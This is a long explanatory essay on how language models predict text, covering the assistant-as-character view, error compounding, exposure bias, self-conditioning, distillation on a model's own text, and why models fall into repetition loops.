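One view of these results is that a chatbot's assistant is a character, and the model predicts what this character would say. Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued that role-play is a useful way to understand language models. In the 2022 essay "Simulators", the pseudonymous writer janus made a related distinction between a model and the characters it simulates. Anthropic's 2026 work on persona selection also treats the assistant as one of many characters that a model can produce. On this view, the assistant is one possible z in the formula for predicting text, and post-training has made it very probable.

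The blogger nostalgebraist added in the 2025 essay "the void" that developers never fully defined this character. As Ko and Geiping summarise the argument, the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training text. This would explain why a chatbot behaves more consistently when someone asks for help with a spreadsheet, where the character's behaviour is well established, than when someone asks about its feelings.

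Lu and colleagues found some support for the view in base models. They used the Assistant Axis from the finished versions of Gemma and Llama to shift the activity of the corresponding base models. After the shift, the models' completions of sentences such as "My job is to" more often described the speaker as a therapist or consultant and less often mentioned a religious purpose. The assistant thus seems to draw on helpful human characters that the model had already learned from its training text.

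Shifting a finished model in the opposite direction changed several traits at once. When asked to act as an economist and say where it came from, Qwen normally named its developer. After the shift, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Larger shifts often produced mystical or theatrical prose. A name, a life story and a way of speaking go together in human writing, so it makes sense that they would change together in a model that has learned to predict what different characters would say.

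The main objection is that post-training changes what the model's probabilities mean. Rewarding the model for a working program makes the tokens that led to it more probable, even if no writer in the training text would have chosen them. After enough of this training, the probabilities no longer estimate what a particular person would write next, so the formula for averaging over writers may not describe them. Lu and colleagues themselves attribute some of the assistant's traits, such as being an AI, to post-training.

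The character view can be made to fit this too, since any behaviour could belong to some character. It is more useful when it predicts an effect that we would not expect from rewarding success alone. A coding agent trained only to write correct and secure programs should not be affected by insecure code unrelated to its task. Yet such code made all three agents in Sun and colleagues' second experiment slightly less secure. The effect may be small because post-training has weakened an older habit of matching the apparent writer, but testing that would require running the same experiment on the agents' base models.

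## How a model's own errors lead to more errors

As a model writes, its own tokens soon make up most of the text it has to continue. If some of them are wrong, the model may make more mistakes by matching the text so far. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and Meta's former chief AI scientist, has argued that accumulating errors make autoregressive language models a dead end.

### The argument from exponential decay

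LeCun's argument, which he presented in a 2023 debate, needs one line of algebra. Let e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If e is the same at every token and does not depend on the earlier ones, an answer of n tokens is flawless with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, an answer of 200 tokens (about 150 words) has a probability of 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, of containing at least one error. Training can lower the error rate, but unless it reaches zero, a long enough answer will almost certainly contain an error. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, LeCun again called these models doomed in September 2025 and recommended a design that predicts abstract representations instead of tokens.

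Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same algebra. They asked how long a task a model can finish. If each step succeeds with probability p, then H steps all succeed with probability pᴴ. Setting this equal to 0.5 and taking logarithms gives

H = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at which the chance of success falls to 50% |
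|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on a test of short questions, but it lets a model handle tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues compare this with results from the research group METR, which found that the length of software tasks leading models could complete half the time was doubling about every seven months. According to the formula, roughly halving the error rate per step, e, every seven months would be enough to produce that growth. Whether the formula gives reason for pessimism or optimism therefore depends on how fast e falls.

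### Three assumptions and the replies to them

The formula assumes that errors occur at a constant rate, are independent, and are never corrected. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and asks whether real systems satisfy these assumptions. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, points out that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

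The assumption that errors are independent matters because mistakes tend to cluster on hard questions. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of its prompts and gets 2% of tokens wrong on the other half. Its average error rate is 1%, but about 51% of its 200-token answers contain no errors, compared with 13% if every token had the same 1% chance of being wrong.

The value of e also depends on how many answers count as right. LeCun's definition allows for several, but Bachmann and Nagarajan state the argument for a single right answer, which inflates e. A writer can usually say "big" instead of "large", so only tokens that leave no acceptable way to continue should count as errors. This matters much more for an essay than for a long multiplication, where any wrong digit makes the result wrong.

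A model can also correct itself. A commenter in the online discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that a chain of thought may reach a wrong answer, notice the mistake and revise it, so the chance of being wrong can fall as the text gets longer. Miranda proposes a simple model of this, in which a text moves between being on track and off track. If it leaves the track with probability e at each step and returns with probability r, the share of time it spends on track settles at

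r ÷ (e + r).

With e at 1% and r at 10%, this is 91% however long the text becomes. Miranda offers the model as a hypothesis to test, particularly for systems that pair a language model with a proof checker. Recovery helps more in a chain of thought, where a corrected error does no harm if the final answer is right, than in a published article, where the error remains in the text.

The same online discussion contains a version of LeCun's argument that does not depend on these assumptions. If a model's predictions differ even slightly from human writing, its text becomes exponentially less probable as human writing the longer it gets. With a difference of 0.01 nats per token, a text of 1,000 tokens is about 22,000 times (e¹⁰) less probable than a typical human text of that length, so the model has to continue text unlike its training data. But improbable text can still make sense, as it would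 if the model only used semicolons slightly too often. The commenter who made the argument expected models to have the most trouble with writing such as scientific papers, because writers of such texts remove their mistakes before publication, which leaves few examples of how to recover from them.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject the constant error rate. They separate a number k of key tokens, which depend on distant text or outside knowledge, from the rest:

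P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

They argue that the error rate on ordinary tokens, e_non, approaches zero as the text provides more context. The result then depends on how quickly key tokens accumulate. The table assumes an error rate of 1% on key tokens and zero on the others.

| Number of key tokens | Flawless texts of 1,000 tokens | Flawless texts of 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Every token | 0.004% | almost none |
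| 9% of tokens | 40% | 0.01% |
| Square root of the length | 73% | 37% |
| Never more than 30 | 74% | 74% |

Only the last two rows avoid exponential decay, so the argument holds only if k grows more slowly than the length of the text. The measurements that Arbuzov and colleagues cite show that key tokens are a small share of all tokens. If that share stayed fixed as the text grew, the decay would be slower but still exponential. Arbuzov and colleagues describe their model as a synthesis of other people's results and have not fitted it to data.

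How far an error spreads may also depend on the kind of text. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) proposes a theory in which accumulated error has an upper limit when each token depends mainly on its neighbours, but not when distant parts of the text depend heavily on each other. Checking the text at intervals reduces the accumulation. Majumdar gives computer code as an example of short-range dependence, but this is doubtful for large programs, where one line may rely on a function thousands of lines away.

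### Exposure bias

The exponential formula gives the chance that a text contains no errors, but it doesn't describe what happens after the first error. That error may lead the model into text unlike anything in its training data. Researchers call this mismatch between teacher forcing and generation "exposure bias".

In the worst case, the damage grows with the square of the length. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of error at each token as long as the text so far is correct. Over 100 tokens, we would expect 0.1 errors. Now suppose that one error makes every later token wrong too. An error at the first token then spoils 100 tokens, an error at the second spoils 99, and so on, so the expected number of wrong tokens is about

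0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1) ≈ 5.

Doubling the length to 200 tokens raises this to about 20.

Arora and colleagues measured where GPT-2 falls between these extremes. They had the model continue 20,000 openings from Wikipedia up to a length of 512 tokens, and treated the predictions of a GPT-2 further trained on Wikipedia as correct. Exposure bias added between 25% and 70% to the total error, depending on the decoding method. The decoding method doesn't affect a model's error on real text, so these differences must arise during generation.

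Arora and colleagues describe the growth as nearly quadratic, but the worst case would have multiplied the error by several hundred, so most deviations evidently did not ruin the text that followed. They also measured error against another model, which may itself be unreliable on strange text. They acknowledge a 2019 study by Tianxing He and colleagues in which language models largely recovered from their own deviations. The two findings are compatible if exposure bias is real but usually modest. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) compared errors on real and self-generated openings in models that process both images and text, and the gap widened as the answers got longer.

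Teacher forcing does not have to produce this growth. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that enough data prevents it if the network can represent the true distribution of texts. Their theorem also gives the size of the penalty if the network cannot. Measure the distance between generated and real texts by D², a quantity that is zero when the two distributions are identical. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases where the best available model has a D² of at most ε², but next-token training on texts of H tokens chooses one with a D² of at least about

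min(1, ε²H).

If the best model's D² is 0.001 and the texts are 500 tokens long, the chosen model's D² could be around 0.5, up to a constant factor.

The standard loss can do even worse if a model gives some real text a probability close to zero. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a modified loss limits the penalty to a factor roughly proportional to H. No token-by-token loss can do better in the worst case, even if an expert scores the learner's own attempts. For a vocabulary of two tokens and a simple class of models, they found an efficient method outside this family that reduces the factor by any fixed amount. The theorem therefore suggests that the problem is most concerning for small models trained to imitate large ones, since they are the least likely to be able to represent what they copy.

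### When a model treats its own words as evidence

Even a perfect predictor can go wrong if it treats its own guesses as evidence about the world. A doctor who writes "the scan shows a fracture" has normally seen the scan, so a model learns that such a sentence is good evidence of a fracture. But if the model writes the sentence without seeing a scan, it is not evidence of a fracture. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this mistake a self-delusion. It gives the example of an imagined restaurant chatbot that says the menu is cheeseburgers, accepts a customer's correction that the menu is tacos, and then says it is cheeseburgers again.

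A simple example has two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model that learns from recordings of the expert correctly predicts that whichever box the expert opens will contain the prize. If the model then has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random and predicts a prize with certainty, although the real probability is one half.

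In the previous section's formula, every token so far changed the probability of each kind of writer. Ortega and colleagues show that a model's own actions should not count in this way. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o what the model observes afterwards. If an expert acted, then

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a).

If the model acted without knowing θ, the middle factor should drop out, because the model's choice contains no information about θ, although the outcome still does.

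A second example, with five slot machines, shows how much this factor can matter. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Before the model plays, each machine has a 20% chance of being the best. Suppose the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should lower the probability that machine 3 is the best to about 8%. But if the model treats its own choice as an expert's, the probability rises to 33%, so it is more likely to play machine 3 again.

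In simulations where machine 1 was the best, a model that counted its own actions as evidence settled mostly on a wrong machine in two of three runs. In one of those two runs, it played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times. When the model did not count its actions as evidence, it was playing mostly machine 1 by the end of all three runs.

This result is compatible with the chain-rule defence of next-token prediction. A perfect predictor that makes up a medical report will still write one as consistent as a real report, because it writes every later sentence to fit the fracture in the first. The problem arises when the report is about a real patient, whose scan may not show that fracture. Ortega and colleagues say the effect should be negligible if the input already reveals the hidden fact, but that no amount of data or network capacity removes it in general. Their calculations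 concern ideal probability models, so they do not measure how often trained chatbots make this mistake.

Experiments with chatbots show similar behaviour. *Pigeonholing* (2026) placed wrong answers earlier in conversations, either as the user's suggestions or as the assistant's own replies, and performance fell by between 10% and 62%. The models often repeated the wrong answers, and their predictions became more confident. This happened even when the wrong answers were picked at random from a multiple-choice list, so the model might never have given them itself. Models that did well without the wrong answers were not reliably more resistant to them.

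### A running total with mistakes in its history

Sinha and colleagues tested directly whether errors in a model's history cause further errors. Their task requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of a set of common five-letter words a number from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model receives one word and must look up its number and add it to a running total. If "apple" is 34 and "river" is −12, the correct answers after these two words are 34 and 22.

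They first tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and required them to answer without a chain of thought. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Larger models completed more turns before making a mistake, but even the best, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the 15th turn without one. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the task went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so the decline did not come just from carrying old mistakes forward.

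The decline could have come from the input's growing length or from the mistakes in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. In this second effect, called self-conditioning, a model makes more errors when its input contains its own earlier errors.

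Scale almost removed the effect of length. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But their accuracy also fell as the researchers added errors to the history. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning uses the ability to learn from examples in a prompt, which would explain why larger models still have it. The calculation about careful and careless programmers leads to the same prediction, since a history full of wrong totals is good evidence that the next one will be wrong too.

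Qwen3 models did not show this effect with their reasoning mode switched on. At turn 100, they were about as accurate after a completely wrong history as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Training with rewards may have taught the models to produce the right answer rather than the most likely continuation. Or the models may have worked out each turn from scratch, because the software deletes earlier chains of thought and the new ones did not refer back to previous answers.

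Rewards cannot be the whole explanation, because the same Qwen3 network can run with reasoning on or off, and self-conditioning appears when it is off. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect either. Keeping only the most recent turns in the input helped Gemma 3 12B, which supports the idea that a model does better when it cannot see its old mistakes. This works for a running total because the latest total contains everything the model needs, but a model writing a novel or a legal argument cannot do without the beginning so easily. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) describes a related approach, in which a model learns to summarise its work so that it can continue from a short input.

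Asking Gemma models to check their earlier totals improved accuracy at first, but accuracy collapsed once the checks had used up the models' input limit. Qwen3's reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

In another test, the models received a whole list of words at once and had to give only the final total. No model that answered directly could handle more than six words at 80% accuracy. The table shows the longest lists that 2025 reasoning models could handle at the same accuracy.

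| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

These counts show how much work a model can do in one answer, but not how well it resists errors in its history. They are also more than a year old. Newer models still do worse on longer tasks in some settings. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where models write code for working 3D scenes, GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-step tasks was about a fifth of its score on short ones. The drop was smaller when the model worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The drop might come from self-conditioning, but a scene with 13 connected steps is also harder to design.

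Evidence that self-conditioning affects practical tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed attempts on three tests of AI agents and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning. An agent that repeats a useless search may be copying its own earlier behaviour, but it may also be unable to come up with a better search.

### A wrong count that never corrects itself

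A single accuracy figure can also hide which part of a task has failed. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) switched off Qwen3 8B's reasoning and gave it a ledger of 400 records, one at a time. For each record, the model had to write how many it had processed so far, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. Its earlier answers stayed in its input.

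In 20 runs, the model never miscounted in 8,000 steps. Its error rate on codes and sums stayed below half a percent, with no clear increase. Only its recognition of duplicates clearly got worse. Its error rate there rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. The model missed repeats of codes that had appeared much earlier and increasingly mistook new codes for old ones.

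Serval then inserted irrelevant text before every record. The count went wrong in all 20 runs, while the error rate on codes and sums hardly changed. In a separate test, he changed one of the model's counts to a number ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number, and its count was still ten too high 20 steps later. When every later message included the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps.

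This failure differs from self-conditioning. The model still added one correctly at each step, so Sinha and colleagues' scoring method would record no new errors. But every count after the change was wrong, as LeCun's assumption of no recovery would predict. A reader who saw only the final number could not tell whether the model had made one mistake or hundreds.

Reminders also kept the irrelevant text from disrupting the count. With a correct reminder before every record, the model made no counting errors in 20 shorter runs. Without reminders, it made errors in 15 runs. A single reminder after the first error failed to bring the model back to the right count in 5 of the 15 runs that needed one. The reminders came from a program that already had the correct count, and counting by one is much easier than most things a model has to keep track of. Serval also tested only models from the Qwen3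 family, without reasoning.

### Training on the model's own text

If a model goes wrong because it never learned to continue from its own mistakes, an obvious remedy is to include those mistakes in training. This idea predates modern language models. In 2011, researchers in robotics and machine learning proposed DAgger, a method in which a learner acts for itself and an expert then shows what to do in the situations it reaches. For example, a self-driving car trained only on good driving has few examples of being at the edge of the road, so an expert needs to show it how to steer back.

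Language-model developers now use two main methods of this kind. In reinforcement learning, the model writes complete answers and receives a reward for each. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model gives its probabilities for each next token, given what the student has written so far. The table compares both methods with training on text from other writers.

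| Training method | Writer of the text | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary next-token training | People | The next token of the real text |
| Distillation on a teacher's text | Teacher model | The teacher's next token or probabilities |
| On-policy distillation | Model in training | The teacher's probabilities at every token |
| Reinforcement learning | Model in training | A reward, often for the whole answer |

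Suppose a student model writes 17 × 6 = 112 in the middle of a solution, when the correct product is 102. A strong teacher would not have written 112, so a student trained only on the teacher's text gets no practice at continuing from such a mistake. In on-policy distillation, the teacher predicts what should follow the student's mistake and may give a high probability to a correction, which the student then learns to write. In reinforcement learning, only solutions that correct the mistake earn the reward, so corrections become more likely, even though the reward does not identify which tokens earned it.

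Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* says the main reason for the method is that a student model can make an early mistake its teacher never makes, then move further and further from the text it trained on. Fu, Huang and colleagues cite public reports from Thinking Machines Lab and the developers of Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 as signs of a shift towards this kind of training.

*Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) provides some direct evidence of the problem these methods address. The researchers trained a student model on 50,000 of its teacher's solutions, then had it rewrite the training material in its own context. They concluded that the student relied too much on the teacher's text, and that longer stretches of that text in training made the problem worse. To remedy this, they added the student's own writing to the training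 data.

*DistillLens* (2026) found that training a student model on its own text (on-policy training) generally produced better answers than training it on fixed text, though it was slower. But this does not show that the answers improved because exposure bias fell. Arora and colleagues had already raised the same objection to earlier remedies. *DistillLens* also reduced exposure bias without the student's own text, by training the student to match its teacher's internal layers as well as its output. A more convincing test would train the same network with and without its own text, then add errors to each version's history, as Sinha and colleagues did.

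On-policy distillation has its own weakness, because the teacher must continue text it would never have written. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) describes this as a second exposure bias, on the teacher's side. If the student's solution is confused enough, the teacher's predictions may be no better than the student's. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) treats the choice of training text as a compromise between staying close enough to the student's writing to include its typical mistakes and staying close enough to the teacher's for the corrections to be reliable.

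## Repetition and loops

A model's own text can also make its later output worse when every token was a likely choice. With greedy decoding, the model often writes something bland and then repeats one sentence until it reaches its length limit. Researchers call this text degeneration and studied it closely in GPT-2-era models. It appeared again in the reasoning models of 2025.

### Why the likeliest text is a poor text

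Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. But so many sequences have roughly 60 heads that almost every run produces one of them, and 100 heads practically never happens. In the same way, the most probable text can be unlike anything people write, even if the model's probabilities are exactly right.

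*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) compared decoding methods by having GPT-2 Large continue 5,000 web pages for up to 200 tokens. One method was beam search, which keeps several partial texts at once and extends the most probable ones. In an article about stranded whales, the beam search output repeated over and over that their number had risen by more than 50 per cent. The table gives the perplexity of each method's output and the share of texts that ended in a loop, meaning a phrase occurring at least three times in a row.

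| Source of the text | Perplexity | Texts ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search with 16 partial texts | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| 40 likeliest tokens, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Text from greedy decoding was far more predictable than human writing, which repeatedly includes less expected words. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this is because people avoid stating the obvious. They doubted that larger models with the same training objective would solve the problem. A better model would not make greedy decoding safe, just as a better estimate of a coin's bias would not make 100 heads in a row a typical result. But this problem comes from always choosing the most probable token, and sampling avoids it.

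### The unreliable tail and nucleus sampling

Plain sampling has the opposite problem, because the model gives too much total probability to the many unlikely tokens. If these tokens hold 2% of the probability at each step, a 200-token text has a 98% chance of containing at least one of them (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). The model then has to continue from the odd word. In the article about whales, plain sampling produced a nonexistent creature called "umidauda".

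Holtzman and colleagues introduced nucleus sampling to remove the tail. It has one setting, p, usually between 0.9 and 1. The table uses p = 0.9 and an imaginary vocabulary of five tokens that could follow "The whale swam towards the".

| Token | Probability | Running total | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| shore | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| boat | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| surface | 0.18 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
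| moon | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0 |
| invoice | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0 |

The method sorts the tokens by probability and adds up the probabilities until the total reaches at least 0.9, which takes three tokens. It discards the other two, divides the remaining probabilities by their total of 0.92 so that they add up to 1, and draws a token. If the model had given "shore" a probability of 0.95, the method would have kept only that token. The older top-k method always keeps the same number of tokens, so it includes poor candidates when a few tokens hold most of the probability and drops good ones when hundreds of words would fit.

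### The objective or the data

Nucleus sampling doesn't change the probabilities the model produces, and Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) argued in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* that these were the real problem. They trained a 16-layer transformer in the ordinary way. With greedy decoding, 43% of the n-grams (short runs of words) in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. Even when the model only had to predict the next word of a real text, its top choice had already appeared in the previous 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the actual next word.

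The second comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. If a repeated word has a 60% chance of coming next, a perfect predictor's top choice is always the repeat, even though the real text repeats only 60% of the time.

Welleck and colleagues proposed unlikelihood training, which adds a penalty for giving probability to words that have already appeared. The loss at each step is

−ln p(xₜ) − α × Σ ln(1 − p(c)), summed over earlier words c other than xₜ,

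where xₜ is the correct next word and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 1, a wrong word from earlier in the text adds 0.11 nats if its probability is 0.1 and 2.30 nats if it is 0.9. In a second version, the model writes its own continuations, and the penalty applies to repeated phrases in them. Fewer than 1,500 updates of this kind greatly reduced repetition without harming perplexity. In human evaluations, beam search with the new model beat nucleus sampling with the ordinary one.

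Welleck and colleagues concluded that the usual training objective causes repetition. But a loss that penalizes repetition should reduce it whatever the cause, so their experiment is better evidence that the penalty works than that the usual objective is the cause.

In 2023, Huayang Li and colleagues blamed repetition on the training data. Vera Zúñiga recounts in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) that they trained GPT-2 on texts sorted by how repetitive they were, and the models' output was about as repetitive as the texts. Blocking attention to repeated words during training reduced the problem. They argued that unlikelihood training works for the same reason, because it penalises repetition in the data.

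Training data may not fully explain why models loop. Vera Zúñiga compared models of similar size trained on the same text, starting each from 96 random pairs of tokens and showing it only the last two tokens at every step. Under greedy decoding, 46% of Pythia 410M's runs ended with a single token repeating forever, compared with about 1% for two models of other designs. These models also differ in their training schedules and other details. In most of the models tested with longer windows, the effect disappeared by 16 tokens, so it may not occur with ordinary prompts.

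### How repetition reinforces itself

Once a model has repeated a sentence, it becomes more likely to repeat it again. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Learning to Break the Loop*, using a model trained on Wikipedia articles, where only 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before. They gave the model a sentence copied up to 100 times and recorded each token's probability in every copy. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love".

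A single earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of its tokens. With further copies, the probability rose almost continuously until it levelled off. This happened even with sentences of random words, but sentences that were more probable to begin with, which greedy decoding tends to produce, reached high probabilities faster.

A modest rise in each token's probability greatly increases the chance of repeating a whole sentence. If each token of a ten-token sentence has a 50% chance of being sampled when its turn comes, the full sentence is repeated about once in a thousand tries. At 90% per token, the chance is 35%, and at 99% it is 90%. Sampling can therefore fail to break a loop that is under way, even though it can prevent one from starting.

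Xu and colleagues' remedy, DITTO, trains the model on artificially repeated sentences. Its loss is lowest when a token's probability in each copy is a fixed fraction of its probability in the previous copy. If the fraction is 0.5, a token with probability 0.8 in one copy should fall to 0.4 in the next. Because the penalty applies to whole repeated sentences, it should interfere less with names and set phrases, which writers have good reason to repeat in a long text.

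Very little repetition in the training data may be enough to create this effect. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, trained small transformers on a path-finding task in which one example in 1,000 circled endlessly between two nodes. As a loop continued, the models' probability of going round again rose towards 1. In models trained without those examples, it stayed roughly level.

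The earlier calculation about careful and careless programmers predicts this. Suppose the probability of another round is 0.3 in an ordinary example and 1 in an endless one. Six rounds then multiply the odds that the example is endless by (1 ÷ 0.3)⁶, or about 1,370, which is enough to make an endless example more likely than an ordinary one.

### Induction heads and repetition neurons

The best-known copying mechanism in a transformer is the induction head. Given the tokens A B C A B, it predicts C. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains how two attention heads do this in a small model. One head adds information about each token to the next position, so the position of C contains information about B. At the second B, the induction head attends to that position and makes C more probable. Models rely on this mechanism to learn from examples in a prompt, but it also helps them copy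 a sentence they have just written.

Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for single neurons instead. In 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four models, they compared every neuron's activity in the 30 tokens before the repetition began with its activity in the 30 tokens after. Switching off the neurons whose activity increased most removed roughly 30% of the repetition. Raising their activity in normal text caused repetition. In one example, the model finished its sentence, then copied text from before the intervention. Raising the activity of random neurons also made many texts repetitive, though not as many.

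Researchers disagree about how repetition neurons and induction heads are related. In Gemma 2B, repetition neurons were most common in some of the same layers as induction heads, but in Pythia and LLaMA their locations did not match well. Hiraoka and Inui suggested that neurons in the middle layers detect repetition and neurons in the last layer do the copying.

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, found evidence against this division. When LLaMA 3.1 8B had to recognise patterns such as XHXH from examples, switching off neurons in the middle layers had little effect, but switching off those in the late layers cut its recall by up to 60%. The late neurons therefore also seem to help recognise patterns. Removing just three of the model's 1,024 attention heads cut recall on letter patterns by about 75%.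 Doan and colleagues propose that induction heads detect a pattern and then activate the repetition neurons. To reduce loops, they recommend switching off the neurons in the middle layers, because this reduces repetition while preserving the model's ability to learn from examples.

Repetition may not come from a single circuit. *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) compares two ways of getting Pythia models to produce the same repeated phrases. In one, the loop arose by itself after an ordinary human-written sentence. In the other, the prompt already contained the phrase twice. When the loop arose by itself, Pythia 1.4B was confident from the start, and many attention heads each contributed a little. When the prompt contained the repetition, the model's confidence was low at first, and some heads worked against repeating the phrase. Two heads were active in both cases,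 but in the loops that arose by themselves, their activity peaked only after a couple of repetitions.

Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with Google's Gemma 4 models in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* When they asked the smallest model for all 88 constellations, it gave 47 mostly correct entries and then wrote "Volans" for the remaining 41. Reversing the effect of one neuron stopped this model's loops on the prompts used to find that neuron, but the 31-billion-parameter model needed changes to 1,062 neurons. On new prompts, the edits cut loops across four models from 46 in 384 answers to 12. But the neurons that seemed most important varied from loop to loop, even with the same prompt. When allowed to write longer answers, the two larger models also kept correcting themselves endlessly about facts they could not recall, which the edits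 had not supplied.

### Why reasoning models loop

Loops became less common as models grew and their instruction data improved, but Pipis and colleagues found them frequent again in open reasoning models. They tested nine such models on the AIME, an American school mathematics contest. They counted an answer as looping if the same 30-gram, a run of 30 consecutive units of text, appeared at least 20 times. A looser rule, ten appearances of a 10-gram, mostly added harmless cases such as a formula used several times.

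With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3 1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, while QwQ-32B, the teacher model whose solutions it had trained on, looped in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the gap to errors in learning. The student looped in 51% of its answers to the hardest problems and 13% to the easiest. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models were an exception and looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then repeated that they were about to present it.

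A learning error can cause a loop when the useful next step is hard to identify and a useless one is easy. Suppose the teacher takes the right step with probability 0.7 and restates an earlier fact with probability 0.3. The right step differs from problem to problem, and the student cannot tell it apart from four others that are equally common in the training data. The student then minimizes its prediction loss by splitting the 0.7 equally among the five steps, giving each 0.14, and leaving restatement at 0.3. Greedy decoding picks the most probable option, so the student restates the fact where the teacher would have taken the right step. If restating the fact does not help the student identify the right step, the student will restate it again.

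Pipis and colleagues prove this for any number n of hard steps that the learner cannot distinguish. If the easy step has probability p, each hard step gets (1 − p) ÷ n. With p = 0.3, the easy step is the most likely once n is three or more. The result depends on both the objective and the learner, because spreading the probability across the hard steps minimizes the loss only if the learner cannot tell them apart.

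### Why a higher temperature hides the fault

Raising the temperature reduces loops, and most developers of these models recommend it. The table shows the student's probabilities from the example above at several temperatures.

| Temperature | Restates the fact | Takes the right step | Takes a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% | 42% |
| 1 | 30% | 14% | 56% |
| 2 | 23% | 15% | 62% |

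The student leaves the loop, but mostly by taking wrong steps. However high the temperature, its chance of taking the right step is at most one in six. The teacher takes the right step 70% of the time at a temperature of 1 and every time at 0.

Pipis and colleagues tested this on a version of the path-star task where the training examples sometimes return to the start or explore a wrong branch. With five branches, the model looped heavily at low temperatures. At a temperature of 1, it reached the goal 72% of the time and averaged 67 tokens, while a perfect learner nearly always succeeded and averaged 25. With shorter paths, which make the first step easier to learn, the loops almost disappeared.

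They also examined a contest problem on which OpenThinker3 1.5B got stuck. From the point where the final loop began, they sampled 50 continuations from this student model and 50 from its teacher at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5, acting as judge, classified one of the student's continuations and 34 of the teacher's as containing a useful insight. At a temperature of 1, the student's count rose only to eight.

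Loops can also arise when no step is hard to learn. In another version of the graph task, the paths in the training examples follow one of five branches at random on every visit to the junction. A trained model gives the branches slightly uneven probabilities, say 0.25 for one and 0.18 for another, and the same branch tends to remain the most probable on later visits. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable branch, so this small difference produces a loop. The model visited one branch about 12 times on average and reached the goal in only 44% of its attempts.

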